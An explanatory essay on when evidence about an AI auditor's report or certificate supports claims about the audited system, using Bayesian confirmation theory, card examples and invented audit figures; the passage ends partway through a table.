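# When evidence about an auditor's report counts as evidence about the audited system

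## Chains of evaluation and what it means for evidence to support a claim

A regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough for some use rarely examines the system. The regulator works from documents, often written by people who worked from other documents. A chain of evaluation is a series of parties, running from the system to the reader, in which each party relies on the record or report of the one before. Each step of reliance is a link. The reader is whoever relies on the end of the chain, such as a regulator, a customer, an insurer or the public.

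Suppose the regulator holds a one-page certificate for a customer-service chatbot. The developer ran the chatbot and kept logs of its tests and use. An auditor spent three weeks on the logs, asked the chatbot some test questions through the developer's interface, and wrote a long report. A certification body read the report and issued the certificate.

The developer observed as much of the chatbot's behaviour as the logging software captured. The auditor saw the logs and the answers to the test questions, but took the developer's word that the logs were complete and that the model behind the interface was the one customers use. The certification body saw only the auditor's report. The regulator has seen one page and relies for everything else on these three organisations, at least one of which wants a favourable result.

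### Audit, evaluation and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In frontier AI auditing, as the paper defines it, an independent outside party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously check what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and to measure the developers' systems and conduct against the standards that apply. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

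Assurance is how confident a reader can justifiably be in a claim about the system, based on a report or chain of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" and "assurance" differently, starting from their meanings in business accounting. There, an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities they represent, and assurance also covers the processes by which the firm produces its records. For AI, the paper uses "audit" for the examination of outcomes, mainly after deployment, and "assurance" for work on both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. Assurance in this sense is something an assessor does, so a reader who receives an "assurance report" should find out what the assessor did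 before inferring any particular degree of confidence from the report's title.

### Drawing the chain

It helps to draw the chain before weighing anything in it. The first thing to draw is S, the system claim, which is the proposition the reader cares about. S needs to be more specific than "The chatbot is safe." A usable S would be "Version 4.2 of the chatbot, with web search on and the standard output filter in place, disclosed another customer's data in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, as of 1 March 2026."

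The version, configuration and date matter because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a developer can materially change the risk by enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter threshold, swapping one safety classifier for another, or routing some users differently at certain times of day. An audit conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to include explicit validity conditions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. If the auditor tested version 4.2 with web search off and the certificate reads "version 4", the audit and the certificate concern different claims, however much we trust the auditor.

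Three more letters complete the notation:

- L, clean logs: the developer's records show no breach of S.
- R, favourable report: the auditor reported in favour of S.
- E, evidence about the report: whatever the reader holds, here the certificate.

Each arrow runs from the thing relied on to the thing that someone produced in reliance on it.

```
S (system claim) --> L (clean logs) --> R (favourable report) --> E (certificate)
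S (system claim) ------ auditor's own tests ------> R (favourable report)
```

The reader reasons against the arrows, from E back towards S, and no step follows by logic alone. L is true if the logs show no breach, even when the logging software was down for a week, and R is true if the auditor reported favourably, even when the auditor was wrong. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for an audit at their lowest level, the auditors found no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an interface, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion could be true of a system that assists with such attacks very well once someone finds the right way to ask.

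Whether the lower arrow belongs in the drawing depends on what the auditor did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of frontier AI developers, describes several kinds of outside assessment. In replication testing, the assessor re-runs the developer's evaluations, so there is a direct arrow from the system, although the developer designed the tests. An assessor who uses different methods, or who attacks the safeguards as a malicious user might, depends less on the developer's choices. In a methodology review, the assessor studies the design of the tests without running them, and so cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs them. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the developer's documented reasoning from test results to safety conclusions. If the auditor only reviewed documents, the drawing has only the upper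 row, and all support for S comes through the developer's records.

Even direct evidence can be about the wrong system. Replicating an evaluation may require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes is often difficult to achieve. An auditor who received a slightly different model has tested a system slightly different from S. At the first of the four assurance levels, auditors take the company's representations largely at face value. At the second, Brundage and colleagues expect them to check that the model they examine is the one the company deploys.

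Some chains are longer than the one in the drawing. If the chatbot's developer built it on another company's model, part of S depends on claims about that model, which have their own chain. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of the downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

### What the reader may be holding

People say "it has been audited" of very different pieces of paper, and E can be any of the following.

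| What the reader holds | Who produced it | What the reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| The full report | The auditor | That R is true, and on what scope, reasoning and conditions |
| A summary | The developer | What the developer chose to pass on about the report |
| A certificate | The auditor or a certification body | That someone judged the result good enough against some standard |
| The auditor's name or accreditation | The developer or an accrediting body | Who did the work and what entry requirements they met, but not what they found |
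| A judgement on the audit's quality | A second reviewer or an oversight body | How well the auditor worked, and so how much the report is worth |

Brundage and colleagues propose that a full report include the audit's scope, its assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions are valid, and recommendations. They expect boards, executives and in some cases regulators to receive it unredacted, while outsiders get a redacted or summarised version. A regulator can therefore be one link closer to the system than a customer is. Someone with the full report has R settled and only has to judge how far R bears on S, whereas someone with a developer's summary must first ask whether the auditor's conclusion was as favourable as the summary suggests.

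A judgement on quality works differently from the other items. Suppose an inspector finds that the auditor skipped half of the planned tests. The auditor still reported favourably, so R remains true, but it is weaker evidence about the system. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could produce such findings, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiered certifications. A reader would learn something from accreditation about an auditor's general competence, but much less about how the auditor carried out a particular engagement.

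### Raising a probability and making a claim probable

Evidence E supports a claim S if and only if learning E raises the probability of S. Fitelson (2011) adopts this principle in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. E can therefore support S even if S remains improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a separate notion under Rudolf Carnap's word "firmness", in which evidence confirms a claim when the claim's probability, given the evidence, is above one half or some higher threshold. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, calls the first notion "increase in firmness" and the second "sufficient firmness".

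An example shows how much they can differ. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 chatbots meet a strict claim about data leaks. An auditor examines all 1,000 and reports as follows.

| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Claim false | 272 | 678 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Before reading the report on one of these chatbots, a reader should put the probability of the claim at 50 in 1,000, or 5%. A favourable report places the chatbot in the group of 320, of which 48 meet the claim, so the probability rises to 15%. The report supports the claim because it triples its probability, but the claim is still very probably false. A developer could truthfully advertise that an independent audit supports the claim, and a buyer who took this to mean that the claim is probably true would be wrong 85 times in 100.

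The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the same point with real figures. An American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% probability of dying during the year. Learning that the person was at least 75 years old raises that probability to 8.2%. The person's age strongly supports the hypothesis that they died, even though the probability that they survived is still about 92%.

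Evidence can also count against a claim that remains highly probable. Suppose a regulator is 97% confident in S, partly because of a favourable report, and then learns that the auditor had three days for the work instead of three weeks. The regulator's confidence drops to 92%, which is still high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician I. J. Good insisted that nobody should say evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim less probable, even when the claim remains close to certain.

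Under this definition, if a favourable report supports S, then the failure to get one must count against S. In the table, only 2 of the 680 chatbots with an unfavourable report meet the claim, so the probability falls from 5% to 0.3%. If a reader would become more confident in S after a favourable report, but also after an unfavourable one because it showed the developer's candour, then the reader's confidence was too low to begin with. Support also depends on what the reader already knows. An insurer who has read the full report will usually learn nothing more about S from the certificate, but the certificate may be the best evidence a customer has.

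### The likelihood ratio

The strength of support has a convenient measure. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the favourable report:

P(R given S) ÷ P(R given not-S) = (48/50) ÷ (272/950) = 0.96 ÷ 0.286 ≈ 3.35

Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. At exactly 1 the evidence is irrelevant, as happens when an auditor passes good and bad systems equally often.

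To use the ratio, the reader turns probability into odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If half of the systems of this kind meet the claim, a reader starts at even odds, 1 to 1. The favourable report multiplies those odds by 3.35, giving 3.35 to 1, or a probability of 3.35 ÷ 4.35, about 77%. A reader who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and the same multiplication gives 3.35 to 19, or the 15% in the table.

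So the same report, from an auditor with the same track record, leaves the first reader fairly confident and the second still doubtful. The ratio separates two disagreements that people tend to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, about scientific experiments, that people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree on how strongly it predicts the data. A sceptical regulator and a hopeful customer could both accept the ratio of 3.35 and disagree only about how probable the claim was before the report.

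Wrongly passing bad chatbots matters more here than wrongly failing good ones. If the auditor had passed all 50 of the good chatbots instead of 48, the ratio would have risen only to about 3.5. If it had passed half as many of the bad ones, 136 instead of 272, the ratio would have doubled to 6.7. It is therefore most useful for a reader with a favourable report to know how often this auditor passes systems that ought to fail.

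One proposition is evidence for another exactly when the second is evidence for the first. *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) collects seven proofs of this classical result. In the table, a favourable report raises the probability of the claim from 5% to 15%, and the truth of the claim raises the probability of a favourable report from 32% to 96%. The reader can therefore ask whether this auditor would be more likely to report favourably on a system that meets the claim than on one that does not, which is easier to answer than how probable the claim is given the report.

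The regulator can also ask about the last link: would the certification body be more likely to issue this certificate if the auditor had reported favourably than if the auditor had not? Often the answer will be yes at both links, but that does not guarantee that the certificate is evidence about the system. The philosopher Richard Feldman proposed the general principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". Fitelson replied with counterexamples, and Roche, who accepts that the principle fails as stated, showed that it holds under a condition known as screening-off. The regulator needs to know whether, in this case, E bears on S given that E bears on R and R bears on S.

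## Why support can fail to pass from a report to the system

Feldman's principle, in its more careful wording, is that "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". He used it in an argument about religious disagreement, which Tal and Comesaña quote in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* A theist and an atheist may each have a private insight that they cannot put into words. Feldman held that each must still take the other's insight into account, because anyone who knows that someone else has evidence thereby has some evidence too.

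If the principle were true, the regulator's certificate would support the system claim whenever there was support at both links, regardless of what else happened between the developer, the auditor and the certification body.

### Learning from evidence we never see

People often rely on evidence they have not seen. *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, by Eder and Brössel, mentions a partner who looks in the fridge and says there is no milk, and a physician who studies an X-ray of our arm and recommends a treatment. Tal and Comesaña imagine a news item saying that cancer researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer with frequent mobile phone use. A reader should become considerably more confident in the link without having seen the data. This would hold even if all the researchers announced that they had excellent evidence and then died before describing it.

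Roche describes a case closer to an audit. You believe there is no departmental meeting at 3:30 today, because yesterday the head of department emailed everyone that it would be at 4:30 tomorrow. You then learn that John, a colleague you trust, is confident that the meeting is at 3:30 today. You do not know why. Perhaps the head changed the time, or the email contained a typo, and John knows about it. You should still become more confident that the meeting is today, because John is usually confident only when he has good evidence. A regulator who trusts an auditor seems to be in much the same position.

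Learning that unseen evidence exists can also lower confidence. In an example of Feldman's that Eder and Brössel discuss, two detectives investigate a crime with two suspects. One detective has evidence against Lefty, and the other has evidence against Righty. Once each learns that the other's evidence is equally good, both should suspend judgement. An auditor who has found nothing wrong with a system should likewise reconsider on hearing that a second firm has found a serious fault, even before learning what the fault is.

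Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, agreed that we can have good reason to believe something because we have good reason to think that others have good reason to believe it, but he denied that such a reason is evidence for the truth of what we believe. On his view, a regulator could be right to rely on a certificate without having any evidence about the system. If support means raised probability, however, such a reason is hard to distinguish from evidence, because a favourable report can make the claim more probable whether or not the reader could follow the auditor's reasoning.

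Support often passes from one person's evidence to another person's belief, but there are exceptions, and Feldman's principle does not allow for them.

### The black card

In Fitelson's best-known counterexample, someone draws a card at random from a standard deck. John knows which card it is, but you learn only that it is black.

Learning that the card is black raises the chance that John knows it to be the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If he does know that, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. By Feldman's principle, "the card is black" should therefore be evidence that the card is an ace. But 4 of the 52 cards are aces, as are 2 of the 26 black cards, so the chance of an ace is 1 in 13 both before and after you learn the colour.

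It is easy to see where the support went if we split the aces into two groups.

| | Before learning the colour | After learning "black" |
|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades | 1/52 | 2/52 |
| Any other ace | 3/52 | 2/52 |
| Any ace | 4/52 | 4/52 |

Learning that the card is black makes the ace of spades more probable but rules out the two red aces, so the probability that the card is an ace stays exactly the same. Someone who reasons only from "black" to "John knows it is the ace of spades" to "ace" will overlook the loss of the red aces.

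Support is not transitive. Evidence E can support a report R, and R can support a claim S about the system, without E supporting S. For example, learning that a card drawn from a standard deck is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades, but not the probability that it is an ace. Tal and Comesaña connect this example with the philosopher Carl Hempel's special consequence condition, under which evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever the claim entails. The condition is false if confirming a claim means raising its probability, since "ace of spades" entails "ace".

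Even with a perfect auditor, support can fail to pass from the report to the system. Suppose an auditor has never passed an unsafe system and never will, so that a favourable report entails that the system is safe. Evidence that makes a favourable report more probable can still be irrelevant to whether the system is safe. Fitelson notes that conclusive evidence that there is conclusive evidence for a claim is plausibly conclusive evidence for the claim, so a reader who was certain that the report was favourable could plausibly be certain that the system is safe. Weaker evidence about the report is not guaranteed to support that conclusion.

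Evidence can also support one claim while counting against another that follows from it. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, a reply to Tal and Comesaña's paper of the same title, Roche gives the example of learning that a card is not a heart. The chance that it is a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and every diamond is red. But the chance that the card is red falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because half of the red cards are hearts.

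### "This finding" and "some favourable finding"

The reader of a certificate seldom knows what the auditor found. Evidence that the auditor has a particular finding, such as no leaks in 10,000 test conversations, differs from evidence that the auditor has some favourable finding, without showing which. Roche calls the first "evidence of specified evidence" and the second "evidence of unspecified evidence". Feldman's principle can be read as a claim about either.

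The black card example refutes the principle for specified evidence. Learning that the card is black makes it more probable that John knows it is the ace of spades, but not that he has conclusive evidence of an ace. Tal and Comesaña point out that he would have such evidence if he had seen any of the four aces, and the chance of this is the same before learning the colour (4 in 52) and after (2 in 26). A defender of Feldman could give up the specified version and keep the other.

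Roche blocks this response with a version in which someone shows John the card only if it is the ace of spades, and otherwise shows him nothing. John does not know this rule, so he cannot infer anything from being shown nothing. He therefore has evidence for an ace only if the card is the ace of spades. The information that the card is black raises the chance that he has this evidence from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the chance of an ace remains 1 in 13.

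Audits can have the same structure if the developer decides what the auditor sees. Suppose a developer runs 100 installations of a chatbot for different customers, and 60 of the installations meet a claim about data leaks. Half of the installations keep logs. Logging is unrelated to safety, so 30 of the 50 logged installations meet the claim, as do 30 of the other 50. A log is clean exactly when the installation meets the claim. The developer shows the auditor only clean logs, and the auditor does not know that the logs are selected this way.

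A regulator interested in one installation learns that it keeps logs. This doubles the chance that the auditor has seen a clean log for it, from 30 in 100 to 30 in 50. The chance that the installation meets the claim stays the same, since 60 in 100 equals 30 in 50. Good logging gives the auditor more chance of finding favourable evidence, so the regulator might well have taken it for a good sign. But it also doubles the chance that there is an unfavourable log, from 20 in 100 to 20 in 50, and the developer withholds those logs. The auditor could truthfully report that every log they saw was clean, and could have reported the same if most of the installations had leaked.

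Another weakness of "some favourable finding" is that almost everybody has one. If John looks at the card and sees a queen, he knows that it is not a two. By itself, "not a two" raises the chance of an ace from 1/13 to 1/12, so even John, who can see that the card is not an ace, has information that favours an ace. Tal and Comesaña give a much stronger example. If the card is the queen of clubs, John knows that it is either an ace or the queen of clubs. Four of the five cards that fit this description are aces, so by itself this information would make an ace 80% probable.

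They conclude that the principle has to specify how strong the evidence is, since we already know that John has some evidence of some strength. The same is true of an auditor, who will see even a very bad chatbot behave properly at some point in three weeks of testing. A developer's summary that the auditor "found evidence of safe behaviour" is therefore almost useless to the reader unless it also includes how strong that evidence was and what else the auditor found.

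### Evidence someone has and evidence there is

Tal and Comesaña think that the card cases still don't address the version of the principle that matters. Both cases concern evidence that John has, but they argue that we should ask whether evidence exists, meaning a true proposition that supports the claim, regardless of who knows it. Roche's case is not a counterexample to this version. A truth that entails that the card is an ace exists exactly when the card is an ace, and "black" leaves the chance of that at 1 in 13. "Black" makes it more probable that John has the evidence, but not that the evidence exists. Likewise, in the logging example, the regulator learned something about how much the auditor was likely to have seen, but nothing about how many installations were safe.

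Tal and Comesaña then refute this version themselves. In their counterexample, someone learns that there is evidence that it rained in a certain place a million years ago, but that it did not rain there then. This information makes it certain that there is evidence of rain, but it can hardly support the claim that it rained, because it includes the fact that it did not.

Such cases arise naturally in audits. Suppose a newspaper reports that an auditor passed version 4.2 of the chatbot in March, and that investigators have since established that it was leaking customers' data in one conversation in 500 at the time. The article is excellent evidence that a favourable report exists, and a favourable report is normally evidence for the system claim, but the article as a whole shows that the claim is false.

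Getting the report itself would not help the reader either. Fitelson considers a version of the principle that requires E and the other person's evidence to support the claim together, even if E alone does not. The black card example doesn't refute this version, because "black" and "ace of spades" together entail an ace. He refutes it with the example of Joe, who has a full head of white hair. The hair makes it more probable that Joe is over 35, and being over 35 makes it more probable that a man is bald. But someone who knows about both Joe's hair and his age knows that he is not bald. Similarly, if a regulator reads the newspaper article and then downloads the favourable report, the two documents together still show that the chatbot leaked.

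The table below shows how the versions relate to the cases. The last column covers cases where there is evidence for the claim but the claim is false, adapted to each version.

| E supports a claim if E supports the proposition that... | Black card, John sees any card | Black card, John sees only the ace of spades | Evidence exists, but the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone has this particular evidence for it | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
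| someone has some evidence of a given strength for it | Not refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| this particular evidence for it is true | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| there is some true evidence of a given strength for it | Not refuted | Not refuted | Refuted |

Eder and Brössel object that the last version is empty, because on Tal and Comesaña's account any evidence would be evidence that there is evidence for any claim. In their example, which again uses a card, "it is a spade" supports "it is a spade and an ace", which entails that the card is an ace. They infer that "it is a spade" supports the claim that some truth entails that the card is an ace. This inference looks mistaken, because there is such a truth only if the card is an ace, and a spade is no more likely to be an ace than any other card. They move from one particular proposition to "some proposition or other", which is the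 step that already failed with the black card.

Their more useful, positive proposal is to treat evidence of evidence as information about a person's epistemic state, meaning what evidence the person has and how they reason from it, instead of as one more fact about the world. Similarly, "the auditor reported favourably" is a fact about an auditor, and its value to a reader of audits depends on what the auditor had seen and how the auditor reached a verdict.

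In *Higher-Order Evidence*, a doctoral thesis that Feldman supervised, Barnett (2016) argues instead that Fitelson's card refutes the transitivity of support but not Feldman's principle. As Barnett reads the principle, E must be evidence both that some other evidence exists and that this other evidence supports the claim. The blackness of the card has no bearing on whether "ace of spades" supports "ace", so on this reading the principle does not apply to the case.

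Barnett agrees that support is intransitive, and he shows it without using probabilities. In his example, you accept a proposition and wonder whether it supports a conclusion. A trustworthy friend tells you that she also accepts the proposition and has no idea whether it supports the conclusion, but that she has independent reasons to be highly confident that the conclusion is false. Her testimony supports the proposition but not the conclusion, even if the proposition does support the conclusion. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save the principle just by giving up the definition of support as raised probability.

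Barnett's reading requires more of E, which is sensible for a certificate. But the principle can still fail under the probabilistic definition, which Barnett rejects. The newspaper article is evidence that the auditor's report exists. Even if the article also described this auditor's reports as usually reliable, the leak would be no less certain.

### Why Feldman's own version cannot fail

After Fitelson criticised the simplest version, Feldman defended a more modest one. On this version, if a person has evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, then the person has some evidence for the claim, but it no longer has to be the same as the evidence about the other person. If a regulator has a certificate that supports the existence of a favourable report, the principle implies that the regulator also has some evidence for the claim about the system, though that evidence need not be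 the certificate.

Fitelson thought that the black card refuted this too. He added a character, Jim, who knows only that the card is black and that John knows which card it is. Fitelson argued that nothing Jim knows supports the card's being an ace. Feldman answered that Jim does have some evidence for an ace, because he has some evidence that John has evidence for the ace of spades. But Jim has similar evidence for every other card it might be, so his beliefs should not change. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, find this reply hard to follow but agree that Fitelson's case fails. Jim knows that the card is black, so he knows that it is not the jack of hearts. Ruling out that one card leaves 51, four of them aces, and 4 in 51 is slightly more than 4 in 52.

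They then show that this version has no counterexamples. For any evidence E and any claim p of which the person is not already certain, E entails "either E or p", so whoever has E also has this disjunction. The disjunction supports p because it rules out some possibilities in which p is false and none in which p is true. With the cards, "the card is black or an ace" is true of 28 cards, the 26 black ones and the two red aces. Four of the 28 are aces, so the disjunction by itself raises the chance of an ace from 1/13 to 1/7.

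Jim should still put the chance at 1/13, because he knows that the card is black, not only that the disjunction is true. Feldman's version guarantees that some consequence of what we know favours the claim. The same is true of any claim, including the claim that the card is not an ace, so the guarantee doesn't help us decide what to believe. A regulator needs to know what the evidence supports as a whole. Comesaña and Tal call Feldman's victory Pyrrhic, and Moretti accepts this verdict in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, although he rejects their replacement for the principle.

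### A strict auditor and a lenient auditor

Cards make the arithmetic easy, but the problem can also arise in less contrived cases. The next example, which uses invented figures, requires only two audit firms with different standards.

A strict firm and a lenient firm each audit 50 systems. The strict firm's clients have 40 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, and the firm passes 32 of the safe ones and 1 of the unsafe ones. The lenient firm's clients have 20 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones, and the firm passes all 20 safe ones and 20 of the unsafe ones.

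| | Safe | Unsafe | Safe and passed | Unsafe and passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict firm | 40 | 10 | 32 | 1 | 33 of 50 |
| Lenient firm | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Both firms | 60 | 40 | 52 | 21 | 73 of 100 |

A regulator knows these figures and is considering one of the 100 systems, but doesn't yet know who audited it or what the result was. The probability that the system is safe is 60%. Learning that it had passed would raise this to 52 in 73, or 71%, so a pass supports the claim that the system is safe.

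Now suppose the regulator learns only that the lenient firm did the audit. This raises the probability that the system passed from 73% to 80%, and a pass is evidence of safety. But only 20 of the lenient firm's 50 systems are safe, so the probability that the system is safe falls from 60% to 40%.

Someone who reasoned link by link would get a very different answer. They would say there is now an 80% chance of a pass, in which case the system is 71% likely to be safe, and a 20% chance of a fail, in which case it is 30% likely to be safe (8 of the 27 failed systems are safe). This gives the system an overall chance of about 63% of being safe. They would find the evidence mildly encouraging, when it should have made them much more worried.

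The mistake is to keep using the 71% figure after learning which firm is the auditor. That figure combines passes from both firms, and the strict firm's passes raise it. Of the 33 systems the strict firm passed, 32 (97%) are safe, compared with 20 of the 40 (50%) that the lenient firm passed. When the regulator learns that the auditor is the lenient firm, a pass becomes more probable but would be weaker evidence that the system is safe.

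A safe system is 8 times as likely as an unsafe one to get a pass from the strict firm (80% against 10%), but only 1.5 times as likely to get one from the lenient firm (100% against 67%). In Barnett's terms, the lenient firm's name is evidence that a favourable report exists, but also that the report does little to support the claim that the system is safe.

The lenient firm's low standards do not account for the whole drop. Suppose each firm had audited 30 of the 60 safe systems and 20 of the 40 unsafe ones, with its standards unchanged. The strict firm would pass 26 of its 50 systems and the lenient firm about 43. Learning that the lenient firm audited a system would then make a pass much more likely but leave the probability of safety at 60%, because both firms' clients would be equally safe. As in the black card example, the evidence would support a pass without supporting safety. In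 the original table, the lenient firm also has less safe clients, which lowers the probability of safety to 40%, just as ruling out hearts made a red card less likely.

Developers with doubtful systems have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, so the two effects may well occur together. A regulator who sees only that most audited systems pass, and that most systems that pass are safe, cannot detect either effect without breaking the figures down by firm.

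Feldman's modest version is true even here, which shows how little it establishes. A regulator who knows that the lenient firm did the audit also knows that either the lenient firm did the audit or the system is safe. That either-or statement is true of 90 of the 100 systems, and 60 of those 90 are safe, so learning it alone would raise the probability of safety from 60% to 67%. The regulator therefore has "some evidence" that the system is safe but, knowing which firm did the audit, should still put the probability at 40%.

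Even after the regulator has seen the result, learning which firm did the audit can change the probability that the system is safe. Among systems that passed, learning that it was the lenient firm lowers that probability from 71% to 50%. Among systems that failed, it lowers the probability from 30% to zero, since the lenient firm failed no safe systems. The firm's identity therefore bears on the system's safety other than through the verdict, and Roche's screening-off condition is meant to exclude cases in which such a connection counts against the claim.

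## The conditions under which support does pass

Learning the lenient firm's name made a favorable verdict more likely but counted against the system. Roche's reply to Tal and Comesaña relies on a theorem by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji that separates these two effects. It can therefore be used to determine when support passes from E, through a report R, to a claim S.

### Shogenji's theorem

Pr(S|E) is the probability of S given E, and ¬R means that R is false. Here ¬R covers an unfavourable report, a withdrawn report, or no report.

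```
Pr(S|E) − Pr(S) =
    [Pr(R|E) − Pr(R)] · [Pr(S|R) − Pr(S|¬R)]     report term
  + Pr(R|E) · [Pr(S|R and E) − Pr(S|R)]          favourable-case term
  + Pr(¬R|E) · [Pr(S|¬R and E) − Pr(S|¬R)]       unfavourable-case term
```

The left side is how much E changes the probability of the claim. The report term is the part of that change that comes through the report. It is how much more probable E makes a favourable report, multiplied by how much difference a favourable report makes to the probability of the claim. The favourable-case term is how much E would change the probability of the claim if the report were favourable, weighted by the probability that it is. The unfavourable-case term does the same for the case with no favourable report.

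The proof is short. After learning E, the probability of S is an average over the two cases:

Pr(S|E) = Pr(R|E) · Pr(S|R and E) + Pr(¬R|E) · Pr(S|¬R and E)

Suppose a reader uses E to update the probability of a favourable report, but doesn't update the probability of S given a favourable report or given none. The reader's new probability for S is Pr(R|E) · Pr(S|R) + Pr(¬R|E) · Pr(S|¬R). The report term equals this probability minus the starting probability, Pr(S), and the two case terms sum to the correct probability, Pr(S|E), minus the reader's.

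The regulator who reasoned link by link about the lenient firm was this reader. For that firm, the three terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | (0.80 − 0.73) × (0.712 − 0.296) | +0.029 |
| Favourable case | 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.712) | −0.170 |
| Unfavourable case | 0.20 × (0 − 0.296) | −0.059 |
| Total | | −0.200 |

The report term alone raises the probability of safety from 60% to the mistaken 63%. With the other two terms, it falls to 40%. For the strict firm, every sign is reversed. Its name makes a pass less likely, which lowers the probability of safety by 0.029, but the case terms add 0.170 and 0.059, bringing it to 80%. Evidence can therefore support a claim about a system while making a favourable report less likely.

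In the black card example, the terms cancel exactly. Learning that the card is black raises the chance of an ace by 0.018 by making the ace of spades more probable, and lowers it by 0.018 by ruling out the red aces.

### Strict and weak screening-off

Support is certain to pass if the case terms are both zero. They are zero when, once it is settled whether the report was favourable, E makes no further difference to S:

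Pr(S|R and E) = Pr(S|R) and Pr(S|¬R and E) = Pr(S|¬R)

Shogenji (2003) showed in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* that probabilistic support is transitive under strict screening-off. The computer scientists Neufeld and Poole had already proved much the same result in the late 1980s, in *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*. They wanted programs to reason with rules such as "birds fly" without numerical probabilities, so they had to know when such rules could be chained.

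In the theorem, only the report term is left, and it is the product of two factors. The first is positive because E supports R, and the second because R supports S, which means that S is more probable with a favourable report than without one. The product is therefore positive, so E supports S.

A certification body that reads the auditor's report and does nothing else comes close to strict screening-off. Suppose it certifies 95% of the systems that have a favourable report and, through clerical errors, 5% of the others, and that these errors are unrelated to the system or the audit firm. Among the 100 systems of the strict and lenient firms, a certificate then raises the probability of a favourable report from 73% to 98%. It raises the probability of safety from 60% to about 70%, slightly less than the 71% that would result from knowing the report was favourable. Neufeld and Poole proved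 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable under strict screening-off, and Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, showed the same for many measures of support.

Now suppose that the body also asks the chatbot a few questions of its own and refuses a certificate if it leaks. The certificate then bears on safety even for someone who knows the verdict, so strict screening-off fails. But this extra bearing is favourable, and can hardly be a reason to deny that the certificate supports the claim. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, accordingly replaced the equalities with inequalities:

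Pr(S|R and E) ≥ Pr(S|R) and Pr(S|¬R and E) ≥ Pr(S|¬R)

This condition, weak screening-off, allows E to count in favor of S independently of the report, but never against S. Both case terms are then zero or more, so they cannot cancel the report term.

Roche used the weak form to explain why you should believe John, the trusted colleague who is confident that the departmental meeting is at 3:30 today. If John's total evidence makes this time highly probable, his confidence adds no further support, since it is only what his evidence warrants. If his evidence falls short of that, his confidence is still a good sign, because when John is confident without good enough evidence, his evidence is usually nearly good enough. So his confidence supports the claim that the meeting is at 3:30.

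In a longer chain, the condition has to hold at each step. A regulator who reasons from a certificate to the auditor's report, then to the developer's logs, and then to the system needs the report to screen off the certificate from the system, and the logs to screen off the report from the system. If the auditor also ran tests independently of the logs, strict screening-off fails at the second step. The weak form usually still holds, because a favourable report from an auditor who also tested the system normally gives stronger support than clean logs alone.

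Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out in *Transitivity and partial screening off* that negative support is not transitive under screening-off. If E counts against R, and R counts against S, then E counts in favor of S, because both factors of the report term are negative and their product is positive. For example, if an expected press release announcing a damning report never appears, a damning report becomes less probable and the system more likely to be safe.

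A simpler condition applies when the auditor never passes a bad system, so that a favourable report guarantees the claim. E then supports the claim whenever it makes a favourable report more probable than the claim was before. Roche attributes this condition, which does not require screening-off, to the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. For example, a regulator who is 60% confident in a system, and then becomes 90% confident that such an auditor passed it, must now be at least 90% confident in the system.

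### What each half of the condition contributes

Weak screening-off has two halves, one for when R is true and one for when R is false. Each draw below is from a standard deck, with aces high. In every row E supports R and R supports S. The not-a-heart, club and two-or-three examples are Roche's, and the other two are Tal and Comesaña's.

| E | R | S | Report term | Favourable case (R true) | Unfavourable case (R false) | Change in S |
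|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a heart | Diamond | Red | +0.056 | 0 | −0.222 | −0.167 |
| A club, the ace of spades or the ace of hearts | Not a spade | Red | +0.122 | −0.556 | 0 | −0.433 |
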